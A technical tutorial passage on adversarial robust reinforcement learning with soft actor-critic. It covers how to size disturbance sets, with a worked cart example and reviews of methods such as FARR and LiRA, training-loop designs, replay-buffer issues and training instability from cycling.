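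With a limit of 0.5 N, the longest stopping distance in training is 0.44 m. A policy that starts to brake 0.44 m from the end always stops in time during training, so the training results would not reveal that the heaviest real cart would hit the end at about 0.67 m/s. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) warns more generally that robustness guarantees hold only relative to the admissible disturbances, and that an unmodelled fault may fall outside them.

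If the adversary's limit is 3 N, the stopping distance increases to 1 m, twice what any real cart needs, so the policy brakes far too early. At 5 N the adversary can cancel any braking force, so no policy can stop the cart and the learner gains little by choosing one action over another. *Taming the Adversary* reports that an unregulated disturbance often makes performance under nominal conditions worse than that of standard, non-robust methods.

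### Where the excess caution comes from

Even the 1 N limit is correct only at full force. The table gives the cart's deceleration in m/s² for several braking forces (a negative value means that the cart speeds up):

| Braking force | Nominal cart | Real cart at 1.25 kg | Nominal cart with 1 N against the braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1 N | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.5 N | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
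| 5 N | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When the control force is zero, the adversary can still push with 1 N, whereas a mass error adds no force and leaves a cart at rest where it is. To hold the cart still in training, the learner must be able to push back with 1 N, which lowers its reward if the task penalizes effort. Gentle braking also appears useless in training because the adversary can completely cancel a 1 N braking force, even though that force would stop the heaviest real cart in 2.5 m. The learner therefore learns to use strong forces and wide margins that the real cart does not require.

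Tying the limit to the control force removes this excess. The adversary picks a number $c$ between 0 and 0.2, and the program applies

$$u=-c\,a$$

When the disturbance limit is tied to the control force, the disturbance must be zero when the learner applies no force and can reach 1 N only at full force. On a plot of disturbance against control force, the fixed limit permits an area four times as large as the tied limit does. Both limits allow for every mass from 1 to 1.25 kg.

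For a cart of mass $m$, $c=1-1/m$, so an adversary that chooses $c$ once per episode is choosing a fixed mass through the parameter channel. This also removes the pessimism of letting the mass change from step to step.

Other errors call for their own terms. Rolling friction, for instance, slows a cart that is coasting, so a limit proportional to $a$ would miss it. In general the limit is a function of state and action, with one value for each coordinate $i$ of the next state:

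$$|f_{\text{real},i}(s,a)-f_i(s,a)|\le b_i(s,a)$$

### From tolerances to a radius

The most direct evidence for a limit is a measured tolerance, such as the cart's maximum load or the manufacturer's range for motor strength. The designer puts the extreme values into the equations of motion, as above. This works only if the equations have the right form and the tolerance holds for every unit throughout its service life.

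Several tolerances may combine. If the cart's motor can also deliver 10% less than commanded, the heaviest cart accelerates at $0.9a/1.25=0.72a$, and the equivalent disturbance grows to $-0.28a$, or 1.4 N at full force. This assumes the weakest motor and the heaviest load occur together. If that is very unlikely, the designer gives up some performance to protect against a rare case.

### Confidence regions from data

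If no tolerance is available, the designer can estimate the error from recordings. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) suggests estimating the nominal model from data and using the estimate's confidence interval as the uncertainty set.

Suppose an engineer pushes the loaded cart 25 times with 5 N and measures an average acceleration of 4.0 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² between pushes. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 3.8 to 4.2 m/s². The data also shift the centre of the set to a nominal mass of 1.25 kg, which leaves an error of at most 0.25 N at full force. Four times as many pushes would halve the width of the interval. But the interval only describes the cart with that load. If the load varies from trip to trip, more pushes with the same load narrow the set without making it cover the other loads.

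The shape of the region also matters. Computing a separate interval for the acceleration at every speed ignores that all the accelerations depend on one mass. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) projects such intervals into the space of the shared parameters. From the same data and at the same confidence level, this gave more effective policies and stronger performance guarantees. Using ellipsoidal sets directly took a lot of computation, because each iteration had to solve an optimization problem for every state and action.

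*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect of the set's shape when the uncertainty is about Q-values rather than dynamics. In a box-shaped set, the Q-values of all actions can be at their lowest at the same time, so the worst case is the same for every policy. An ellipsoid or a convex hull links the Q-values, so the worst case depends on which actions the policy favours.

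Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, set a limit that varies with state and action by training a neural network to bound the difference between two models. They compare the models' next states on a grid of states and actions and fit the network so that its output is as low as possible while staying above every observed difference. They add a margin for points between the samples, which relies on a bound on how quickly the difference can change.

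That margin can be larger than the fitted bound itself. For a wheeled robot with a two-dimensional state, the fitted bound on the first coordinate was at most 0.11, but the paper's formula and constants give a margin of more than 0.17. Collecting the data and fitting the network took about a day and a half. The "real" system was a more detailed simulator, so the result does not measure the gap between the model and hardware.

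Randomness also makes the uncertainty set harder to size. In the follow-up paper *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller based on an earlier bound that assumed a deterministic simulator. Of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, 44 ended in a collision. Their new method repeats each measurement and bounds, with a stated probability, the difference in the average next state between the simulator and the real system. A single step can still deviate by more than this bound, so an adversary limited to it may not reproduce the largest random errors.

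Conformal prediction sets a limit on the model's error without assuming a particular distribution. In the simplest version, the designer sets aside 99 recordings, ranks them by the size of the model's error, and takes the 95th smallest error as the limit. A new recording then has at least a 95% probability of falling within the limit, provided it comes from the same conditions. For a controller, each recording should be a whole run, because successive steps of a run depend on each other.

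*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) presents a method that also learns the shape of the set. The method fits flat faces to the directions of error that matter most to the decision, then recalibrates the size so that the coverage guarantee still holds. It is designed for robust optimization in general, and its guarantee is about coverage of an outcome, not the return of a trained policy.

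### The largest radius that leaves nominal return intact

The radius can also be chosen by its effect on the learner's performance. The designer trains policies at several radii, tests each on the nominal model and keeps the largest radius at which the return stays within, say, 5% of ordinary SAC's. This requires only simulator runs, with several random seeds per radius to separate the effect of the radius from chance.

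The weakness of this choice is that it uses no evidence about the real system. A designer might find that the fixed 1 N limit makes the cart's policy use too much effort and settle for 0.5 N. The policy would then perform well on the nominal cart, but its training would no longer cover the heaviest cart under full braking. The tied limit might pass the same test while still covering every load. A large drop in nominal return is therefore a reason to check the shape of the set before reducing its size.

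Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, take a finished policy and look for the largest set of sensor errors that keeps the loss of return within a chosen tolerance. Their method allows a different limit for each state and each coordinate. In a preliminary test on a hopping robot, they added a constant error of 0.4 to one sensor reading at a time. An error in the torso's angular velocity reduced the average reward from about 3,550 to about 415, but the same error in the torso's angle made almost no difference.

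The method addresses false observations at test time rather than changed dynamics in training, and its calculation is approximate, so the actual loss can exceed the tolerance. But the test shows how much the scale chosen for each coordinate can matter, which is also a concern for the next-state channel.

### Updating the set during deployment

Data collected during operation can shrink an uncertainty set that was initially too large. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) starts with a list of possible threats at each location. Each observation updates their probabilities and may remove some from the set, and the planner recalculates its route at regular intervals. Once only one possibility remains at each location, the robust calculation is the same as the ordinary one.

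*Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) applies a related idea to moving obstacles by learning a set of possible motion distributions while the robots operate. Its finite-sample guarantee assumes that the learning method correctly identifies the number of motion patterns and which data belong to each.

Both methods recalculate their decisions as the set changes. A policy trained with SAC does not adapt when the set shrinks, so the designer would have to retrain it or supply the current estimate as an extra input. The data also depend on the policy that collected them. If a cautious policy never brakes the cart at full force, its recordings contain no direct evidence about full braking.

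### Averaging over the set

A set may remain too harsh even when the designer has no grounds for making it smaller. Derman and colleagues therefore replace the worst case with an average. The designer supplies a probability distribution $\mu$ over the models in the set, and the soft-robust objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\left[R(\pi,P)\right]$$

Putting more weight on harmful models makes the policy more cautious. The distribution treats each state independently, which allows the algorithm to work with a single average model $\bar P=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}[P]$. The critic's target, leaving out SAC's entropy term, becomes

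$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\bar P(s,a)}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

For the cart, sampling from $\bar P$ means drawing a new mass at every step. Domain randomization usually draws one mass and keeps it for the whole episode, so a heavy load has more time to affect the cart.

Derman and colleagues compared ordinary, robust and soft-robust learners on three small problems. One was balancing a pole on a cart, with an uncertainty set of five pole lengths drawn around the nominal one. The soft-robust learner did better than the robust one near the nominal length and better than the ordinary one on longer poles. Its performance also fell between the other two on a pendulum with uncertain mass, but the pendulum results varied so much between episodes that the comparison used each learner's best average over 200 episodes. That measure can hide the failures a robustness test is meant to reveal.

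The distribution $\mu$ also stays fixed during training, so it never concentrates on the models on which the learner currently performs poorly. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) mentions an intermediate option of averaging over only a quantile of the set.

### Excluding impossible conditions

Averaging does not help much if most of the set is hopeless. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, remove conditions in which no policy could succeed. Their method, FARR, calls a parameter value $\omega$ feasible if a policy trained for that value alone can reach a return of at least $\lambda$:

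$$\mathcal{F}^\lambda=\left\{\omega\in\Omega:\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P_\omega)\ge\lambda\right\}$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$, for example as the lowest return that an ideal policy should reach in deployment. An adversary that picks an infeasible value receives a large penalty, so it gains nothing by making the task impossible.

FARR does not require the designer to know the feasible set in advance. In each round, it adds a few random parameter values and trains a separate policy on each to estimate the best achievable return. It then computes an equilibrium between the learner policies and parameter values collected so far, and trains a new learner policy against the adversary's equilibrium mixture. The result is a mixture of policies, with one drawn at the start of each episode.

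A small grid world shows why this can matter. The learner searches a platform for a hidden goal, losing one point per step and 15 if it steps into the surrounding lava. The adversary may hide the goal in the lava, where the learner can't reach it safely. Under the ordinary worst-case objective, the adversary always hid it there, and the learner came to jump into the lava at once because searching only added to the loss. Domain randomization had the same outcome, since most of the possible goals were in lava. With $\lambda=-10$, FARR excluded those goals and achieved the best worst-case reward on the others.

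Lanier and colleagues also tested running, hopping and walking robots in MuJoCo, using three values of $\lambda$ for each. The adversary chose the distribution of random pushes on the torso. Training with FARR produced policies with high worst-case reward over the feasible pushes, whereas training with the ordinary worst-case objective consistently failed. Domain randomization did comparably well for some values of $\lambda$, but its policies had weaknesses at others.

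FARR takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate training run for every candidate, and random search becomes less practical as the number of parameters grows. FARR can also keep disturbances that are feasible but unrealistic. If the cart has to stop from 2 m/s within 0.8 m, it needs a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², so FARR would exclude an opposing force above 2.5 N. But it would keep the 1 N push on a stationary cart, because a policy can cope with it, even though no load produces such a push.

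### Adjusting the adversary's strength

Kobayashi (2024), in *LiRA*, keeps a fixed maximum disturbance but adjusts how aggressively the adversary uses it. LiRA is a model-based method: it learns to predict the next state and reward, then plans actions with those predictions. It compares a prediction made with knowledge of the disturbance $u$ to one made without it, and limits the difference to a tolerance $\kappa$:

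$$\ln p(s',r\,|\,s,a,u)-\ln p(s',r\,|\,s,a)\le\kappa$$

An automatically tuned weight pulls the adversary back towards mild random noise when the difference exceeds the tolerance, and lets it become stronger when the difference is smaller. The weight can depend on the state, so the adversary can be weaker when a robot is about to fall and stronger when the robot is standing firmly.

Kobayashi tested LiRA on a simulated worm-like robot with two to four disturbed joints in its tail. The score combined performance losses under ordinary noise and under stronger disturbances, so values closer to zero are better. With three disturbed joints, LiRA scored −553, compared with −759 for a full-strength adversary and −768 for mild noise alone. With four joints, LiRA's lead over the full-strength adversary was small (−360 against −394). LiRA had the best average in all three versions of the task, but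 the reported ranges overlap.

LiRA also trained a real four-legged robot from less than two hours of recorded data, although the whole experiment took more than six hours. The robot learned to hold its position against small forces and to step in the direction of large ones. Under simulated pushes of about 150 N, roughly its own weight, its return rose from 682 halfway through training to 703 at the end. A person then pulled it in four directions, and it kept its balance.

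When Kobayashi extended training from 80 to 120 minutes, the disturbances became more aggressive and the robot fell more often. The weight adjusted too slowly to correct this, possibly because the buffer contained few examples of the worst cases. The designer must still choose the tolerance and the maximum disturbance, and Kobayashi found the tolerance by manual search.

LiRA's tolerance applies to prediction rather than return, so a version for SAC would need a different measure of how much the disturbance hurts. Weakening the adversary also doesn't correct an uncertainty set of the wrong shape. Halving the adversary's force on the cart would reduce the unrealistic push at rest to 0.5 N, but it would also halve the force at full braking, where the heaviest load requires the full 1 N.

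## Building the training loop

In SAC, the simulator's dynamics reach the learner only through the next state $s'$ in each stored transition. An adversary can therefore change $s'$ at two points. In an in-simulator loop, it disturbs the simulator before the program stores the transition. In a shifted-target loop, the simulator runs undisturbed, and the adversary changes $s'$ when the program draws the transition from the replay buffer and computes the Bellman target. *RobustRLlib* (2026), which presents a library and benchmark of robust reinforcement learning algorithms, similarly divides the field into methods that change the training data and methods that change the learning objective or algorithm.

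### The in-simulator loop

Here the adversary is a second SAC agent that plays a zero-sum game against the controller inside the simulator. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) describes outside forces and blended actions as versions of this game, so the same loop works for both channels, and only how the simulator uses $u$ changes.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, write the loop out for SAC and apply their method to a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. The learner and the adversary share one pair of critics, which take the disturbance as a third input. $Q(s,a,u)$ is then the expected discounted reward after the learner picks $a$ and the adversary picks $u$. With $\alpha$ as the learner's temperature and $\beta$ as the adversary's, the loop is:

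```
repeat for each simulator step:
    a ~ π(·|s)                       learner's action
    u ~ ν(·|s)                       disturbance, within its limit
    (r, s') = simulator(s, a, u)
    store (s, a, u, r, s') in the buffer

    draw a batch of (s, a, u, r, s') from the buffer
    a' ~ π(·|s'),  u' ~ ν(·|s')
    y = r + γ [ min Q_target(s', a', u')
                - α log π(a'|s') + β log ν(u'|s') ]
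    critics:    reduce (Q(s, a, u) - y)²

    a_new ~ π(·|s),  u_new ~ ν(·|s)
    J = min Q(s, a_new, u_new)
        - α log π(a_new|s) + β log ν(u_new|s)
    learner:    change π to raise J
    adversary:  change ν to lower J
    move the target critics slightly towards the critics
```

The two logarithms have opposite signs because the learner raises $J$ while the adversary lowers it, and each agent earns a bonus for its own randomness. The critic loss printed in Wang and colleagues' paper has neither logarithm. The version above includes both so that the critics estimate the quantity the two agents optimize.

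The adversary's gradient comes from differentiating the critic with respect to its third input, the disturbance $u$. This derivative estimates how a small change in $u$ would affect the policy's expected return. The policy never receives $u$, so the adversary and the critics can be discarded after training. The adversary's network can conveniently output values between −1 and 1, which the simulator then multiplies by the disturbance limit. This keeps the usual entropy target reachable even when the limit is very small.

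Blending the actions allows a simpler critic because the next state and the reward depend on $a$ and $u$ only through the executed action $\tilde a=(1-\rho)a+\rho u$. The program can therefore store $\tilde a$ and train an ordinary critic $Q(s,\tilde a)$. To update either agent, the program draws fresh samples of $a$ and $u$, blends them, and passes the gradient through the blend.

### The shifted-target loop

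Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, leave the simulator alone. Their adversary is a function $\delta_\psi(s,a)$ with weights $\psi$, and its output is a small shift of the stored next state. Let

$$\hat s=s'+\delta_\psi(s,a),\qquad a'\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|\hat s)$$

The method then has three losses. The policy keeps SAC's own loss, and those of the critic and the adversary are:

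$$J_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\left[\left(Q_\theta(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[Q_{\bar\theta}(\hat s,a')\right]\right)^2\right]$$

$$J_\delta(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D,\,a'}\left[Q_\theta(\hat s,a')\right]$$

The critic learns an action's value using the shifted state as the next state. The adversary adjusts its weights to lower the critic's estimate at that state.

As printed, the critic loss omits SAC's entropy term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'|\hat s)$. It also shows one critic where SAC normally takes the lower of two. If an implementation followed the formula literally, the policy would still earn a bonus for randomness in the current state, but the critic would give no value to randomness later on. The pseudocode below restores both features:

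```
for each episode:
    pick one of the adversaries δ at random
    for each simulator step:
        a ~ π(·|s)
        (r, s') = simulator(s, a)        no disturbance
        store (s, a, r, s') in the buffer

        draw a batch of (s, a, r, s') from the buffer
        d = δ(s, a)
        if length(d) > ε:  d = d × ε / length(d)
        s_hat = s' + d
        a' ~ π(·|s_hat)
        y = r + γ [ min Q_target(s_hat, a') - α log π(a'|s_hat) ]
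        critics:    reduce (Q(s, a) - y)²
        learner:    ordinary SAC policy update
        adversary:  change δ to lower Q(s_hat, a')
        move the target critics slightly towards the critics
```

The line that rescales $d$ projects it onto an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. This shortens any shift longer than $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction.

The target must use the shifted state in both the policy that picks $a'$ and the critic that evaluates it. If the critic received the original $s'$ while the policy received the shifted state, the program would train the controller against sensor error instead of model error, because the policy would act on a state different from the machine's actual state.

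The loop needs no write access to the simulator, so it can also use transitions recorded on a real machine. But the stored reward does not change with the shift. If the reward measures forward speed, for example, a shift that slows the robot lowers only the later rewards. The shift has no effect on a transition that ended in a fall, because the target there is the reward alone. It also cannot turn a normal step into a fall, although it can move the robot to a state to which the critic gives a low value because falls often follow it.

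### How a small shift accumulates

The radius in Stanton and colleagues' main experiments is $\exp(-5)$, or about 0.0067. To see the effect of such a small shift, suppose the reward is 3 at every step, the discount factor is 0.99 and the critic values the next state at 300. Without an adversary or an entropy term, the target is $3+0.99\times300=300$, so the estimate is already consistent.

Suppose also that the critic's slope is 100, meaning that a small move in the worst direction lowers the value by 100 times the distance moved. The worst permitted shift lowers the next state's value by about 0.674 and the target by about 0.67. This is a change of 0.2%. But the next state's own target contains the same loss, as does the target of the state after that. If nothing counters the shift and the slope stays constant, the value $V$ settles where

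$$V=3+0.99\,(V-0.674)$$

The solution is about 233, 22% below the starting value. In general, for slope $L$, the total loss is $\gamma L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 99 times the loss from a single shift. At a radius of 0.03, the shift would cancel the whole reward and the value would settle near zero, so the range of useful radii can be narrow.

The learner can counter the shift by moving to states where the critic is less steep. Suppose that a more careful gait earns a reward of 2.8 per step and that the critic's slope along it is 20. Its undisturbed value is 280, lower than the original gait's 300, but its value under the shift settles near 267, compared with 233 for the original. The policy update therefore favours the careful gait. The adversary can cause this change without knocking the robot over, because the shift lowers the value of states where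 the critic is steep.

The calculation assumes the worst direction at every state. A trained adversary finds it only approximately, so the actual loss is usually smaller.

### The experiments by Stanton and colleagues

Stanton and colleagues used a linear adversary, which computes each coordinate of the shift as a weighted sum of the state and action coordinates. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state coordinates and 3 action dimensions, this requires only 154 weights, plus any constant terms. They kept two such adversaries and drew one at random at the start of each training episode. This is a simple form of adversary population, meant to prevent cycling.

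Every run lasted 3 million simulator steps, and the team trained each method with 10 random seeds. The replay buffer held 1 million transitions, the batch size was 100 and the learning rate was 0.001. The team fixed the temperature at 0.2 instead of tuning it automatically. The program normalized the states by their running mean and variance. If the shift applies to these normalized states, a radius of 0.0067 is less than 1% of a coordinate's typical variation, and coordinates measured in metres and in metres per second are on a comparable scale.

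The team compared ordinary SAC, SAC with Gaussian noise in place of the adversary's shift, and adversarial SAC. Each method received the same amount of computation for tuning and had to use one group of settings for all five robots. After training, the team multiplied either all of a robot's body masses or all of the friction coefficients by a constant and measured the return of the unchanged policy. The masses went up to about 16 times their normal values for Ant, a four-legged robot, and about 4 times for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

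On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, policies trained with the adversary kept a high return over a wider range of both masses and friction coefficients than the baselines did. Their returns on the unmodified task also seemed to vary less between seeds, and learning was about as fast as with ordinary SAC. HalfCheetah and Humanoid showed no gain in robustness, and the adversary noticeably affected learning speed on both.

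Varying the radius did not solve this. The team tried values on a logarithmic scale from about $\exp(-8)$ to 1 and scored each policy by the area under its curve of return against mass or friction, relative to SAC. A radius of $\exp(-5)$ worked well for the three robots that benefited, but HalfCheetah and Humanoid did not improve. Stanton and colleagues suggest choosing the radius for each task by its effect on nominal return, but on those two this would produce a policy similar to SAC's.

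They also replaced the trained adversary with a direct calculation. For a very small radius, the worst shift is in the direction that lowers the Q-value fastest, $-\nabla_s Q$. This gradient can be computed from the critic at every state without any extra training. Such attacks are standard in image classification, but here the linear adversaries gave the most consistent improvement across robots and tests, ahead of gradient shifts and Gaussian noise.

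Stanton and colleagues conjecture that the gradient often points to states where the critic is wrong rather than states that are bad for the policy. The linear adversary learns from the same critic, so it is exposed to the same errors. Its advantage may come from having to use the same few weights in every state. An error confined to a few states barely affects those weights, whereas the gradient follows it exactly.

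The paper appeared at a 2021 NeurIPS workshop and describes its results, all from simulation, as initial. Most later adversarial versions of SAC have used in-simulator loops. Examples include *UACER*, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* and the action adversary of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*. The first two compare their methods with SAC and four adversarial methods, but not with the shifted-target loop.

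*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses the same shift to test policies trained on recorded data, moving each next state to the nearby point with the lowest Q-value. At the largest disturbance, the paper's method lost 37.9% of its performance, while the two comparison methods lost 73.6% and 84.0%.

### Shared or separate critics

When the training loop runs in a simulator, the two agents can share critics, as in Wang and colleagues' work, or each have their own. Sharing works because the game is zero-sum, so the adversary's value is the learner's with the sign reversed. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, prove a version of this symmetry for adversaries that attack a policy's sensors. While the learner's policy is held fixed, the program can obtain the best adversary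 from the learner's critic without a separate value function.

*UACER* and the risk-sensitive method use separate critics. The learner's critics estimate $Q_p(s,a)$ and the adversary's estimate $Q_a(s,u)$, so each agent treats the other as part of the environment. Before any additions specific to the two papers, the learner's target is SAC's usual one. The adversary's has the same form with the sign of the reward reversed:

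$$y_a=-r+\gamma\left(\min_i \bar Q_{a,i}(s',u')-\beta\log\nu(u'|s')\right)$$

Here $\bar Q_{a,i}$ are the adversary's target critics.

Shared and separate critics handle estimation errors differently. Suppose two shared critics value the outcome of a push at 290 and 300. Taking the lower value is cautious for the learner, but it makes the push look more harmful than the average estimate does, so the adversary may favour pushes that only make the critics disagree. Separate critics trained on the negative reward would give the adversary corresponding estimates of −290 and −300. The lower value, −300, implies less harm from the push, so both agents are cautious when estimating their own returns.

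Separate critics are also necessary when the adversary's reward is not exactly the negative of the learner's. The risk-sensitive method, for instance, adds a penalty when the robot is close to falling. The drawback of separate critics is that $Q_p(s,a)$ depends on the adversary's current policy, so each time the adversary changes, the correct value of every learner action changes, even if the learner's policy stays the same.

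### Order and frequency of updates

The agents can take turns over long phases or update together on every batch. *UACER* alternates, as Pinto and colleagues did. In each of its 200 iterations, it trains the adversary against a frozen learner, then the learner against a frozen adversary. Each agent faces a stationary problem during its own phase, but both agents must interact with the simulator in both phases, and data from one agent's phase does not go into the other agent's buffer.

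Wang and colleagues update the learner and then the adversary in the same loop, and multiply the adversary's learning rate by a fixed ratio. A ratio above 1 lets the adversary adapt faster than the learner. This fits the worst-case objective, because a slow adversary would train the learner against disturbances that were harmful to an earlier policy. Stanton and colleagues specify no separate ratio or learning rate for the adversary, so anyone who reimplements their method has to choose these values.

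One of Nakanishi and colleagues' baselines alternated between training a SAC learner and training an adversary with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which, like TRPO, needs fresh data for its updates. On HalfCheetah, this baseline used 6 million simulator steps, 5 million of them for the adversary, and took 13.5 hours, compared with 1 million steps and 4.2 hours for ordinary SAC on the same type of graphics processor.

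The paper's own method, VALT-SOFT, trains the adversary from the learner's replay buffer once every 1,000 to 2,000 steps. It needed no extra simulator steps and took 10.1 hours. Part of the additional time went to a separate term that smooths the policy. Its return under the strongest attack was 3,584, compared with 1,823 for the alternating baseline. The exact interval between adversary updates had little effect on robustness.

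The critic and policy updates must also account for the same adversary. When Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary from the policy update but kept it in the critic's target, the return on Ant without any attack fell from 3,293 to 993 for VALT-SOFT, and from 6,251 to 3 for a variant that uses gradients to search for the worst observation. They suspect that the critic's estimates became increasingly pessimistic about attacks to which the policy never adapted.

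Stanton and colleagues' policy loss can be correct even though it contains no adversary. When the dynamics change, the policy still sees the true state, and the critic's value for each action already includes the effect of later disturbances. In a sensor attack, by contrast, the policy acts on a false observation, so its update has to include that observation.

### Old adversaries in the replay buffer

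SAC is efficient because it reuses old transitions, but when the adversary acts inside the simulator, those transitions come from earlier versions of the adversary. In a full buffer of 1 million transitions, with one added per step, the average transition is 500,000 steps old. If the adversary updates at every step, it has been updated 500,000 times since that transition was collected.

Storing $u$ solves most of this problem, because the simulator's response to a given state, action and disturbance does not depend on which adversary chose the disturbance. Old transitions therefore remain valid for learning $Q(s,a,u)$, and the target uses a next disturbance $u'$ from the current adversary.

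A critic that doesn't take the disturbance as input has to average over the disturbances in the buffer. Suppose half of the buffer comes from an early adversary that did not push, and the learner's action was worth 100. The other half comes from the current adversary, which pushes hard and reduces that value to 80. The critic $Q_p(s,a)$ learns 90, which is too high for the current adversary. The critic $Q(s,a,u)$ correctly learns 100 for no push and 80 for a hard push. However, $Q(s,a,u)$ can still be wrong about disturbances that are not in the buffer.

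Separate buffers reduce the mixing but do not eliminate it. In *UACER*, the learner's buffer receives data only while the adversary is frozen, but the published algorithm does not empty the buffer between iterations, so transitions from earlier adversaries remain. Using a smaller buffer or sampling recent transitions more often would reduce their influence, but the learner would reuse less data.

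The shifted-target loop avoids this kind of ageing because its buffer contains only undisturbed transitions, and the program recomputes the shift from the current adversary each time it samples one. The data still age relative to the learner, as in ordinary SAC, because they come from states that older policies visited.

### Whose actions fill the buffer

The designer also decides how much of the data to collect under disturbance. If all of it is disturbed, an untrained learner may fail so often that the data contain little useful behaviour. Without any disturbance, the buffer may lack the states that disturbances lead to.

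Nakanishi and colleagues tested this choice for sensor attacks. They varied the share of training data for which the policy acted on attacked observations, then measured the return both without an attack and under the strongest of a range of attacks:

| Robot | Training data collected under attack | Return without attack | Return under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | None | 9,083 | 1,290 |
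| HalfCheetah | Half | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| HalfCheetah | All | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| Ant | None | 6,062 | 40 |
| Ant | Half | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| Ant | All | 6,069 | 2,908 |
| Ant | All, with the attack growing stronger | 6,420 | 3,022 |

Each row shows the results of one policy, from the median seed, over 20 episodes. On HalfCheetah, ordinary SAC scored 10,985 without an attack and −51 under the strongest attack. On Ant, it scored 6,583 and −1,953. The Ant policies, unlike the HalfCheetah policies, also had the smoothing term in their loss.

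On HalfCheetah, collecting more data under attack made the policy more robust but lowered its return when there was no attack. On Ant, collecting no attacked data left the policy almost as vulnerable as if it had learned nothing, even though the critic and policy updates included the adversary. The other three Ant policies differed little compared with the variation between episodes.

With a full-strength attack from the start, three of eight training runs on Ant, each with a different seed, settled on poor policies, compared with a typical two of eight. When the attack began as nearly random noise and grew stronger over the first 2.7 million of 3 million steps, learning was stable in all eight runs. Nakanishi and colleagues generally recommend an even mix of attacked and normal data, and regard the mismatch between the buffer and the current policy as an open problem.

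These numbers do not carry over directly from sensor attacks to model error, but Nakanishi and colleagues' explanation for HalfCheetah does apply. If the buffer contains only favourable states, the critic accounts for what an adversary could do one step away from those states but has no data from further away. The shifted-target loop has this kind of buffer. Stanton and colleagues' gains on three robots show that the loop can still work, as do Tessler and colleagues' results for the noisy-action formulation.

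In an in-simulator loop with a shared critic, it is simple to mix episodes with and without disturbances. The program sets $u=0$ in some episodes and stores the zero, so the critic learns the value of acting without a disturbance. With separate critics and no record of $u$, the same episodes cause the learner's critic to underestimate the adversary's effect.

A shifted-target loop can also collect disturbed data if the program can overwrite the simulator's state. The program should then store the simulator's original next state but continue the episode from the shifted one. If it stored the shifted state, the target would shift it a second time, and the learner would train against disturbances of up to twice the intended radius.

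## Keeping the training stable

The learner's return can fall during adversarial training because the adversary has found a better disturbance, as intended. It can also fall because the two agents cycle through the same policies, because the adversary is too strong for the learner to gain useful experience, or because the critics supply wrong gradients. These failures need different remedies, so the program should record more than the return. Useful additions are the return with the disturbance switched off, the return against saved copies of earlier adversaries, the average size of the disturbance, and the gap between the critics' estimates.

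### Cycling

Two agents that each follow their own gradient can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. A game with one number per agent shows how. The learner picks $x$ to raise $f(x,y)=xy$, and the adversary picks $y$ to lower it. At the equilibrium, $x=y=0$, neither can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

$$x\leftarrow x+0.1\,y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-0.1\,x$$

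The new squared distance from the equilibrium is

$$(x+0.1y)^2+(y-0.1x)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, so the distance grows by about 64% in 100 steps. The agents spiral outwards, completing one turn about every 63 steps, and the learner's return swings more and more widely around zero.

Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. With steps of 0.01, the agents need about 1,000 updates to turn through the same angle, and the distance still grows by about 5%. If the agents take turns, so that the adversary responds to the learner's new $x$, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. A small penalty on extreme choices brings the agents to the equilibrium. With $f(x,y)=xy-0.05x^2+0.05y^2$ and simultaneous steps of 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 39% in 100 steps. SAC's entropy bonuses can have a similar damping effect,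 because an agent's bonus shrinks as it settles on a single response, but this effect weakens as the temperatures fall.

In a full training run, cycling can make the learner's return rise and fall repeatedly. A clearer sign is that the learner does well against the current adversary but poorly against an older copy of it.

The training curve can also look good while the learner is still easy to exploit. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained agents with different random seeds and then swapped their adversaries. An agent trained with a single adversary scored well against its own adversary but very badly against those from other seeds, even though all the adversaries had the same limits.

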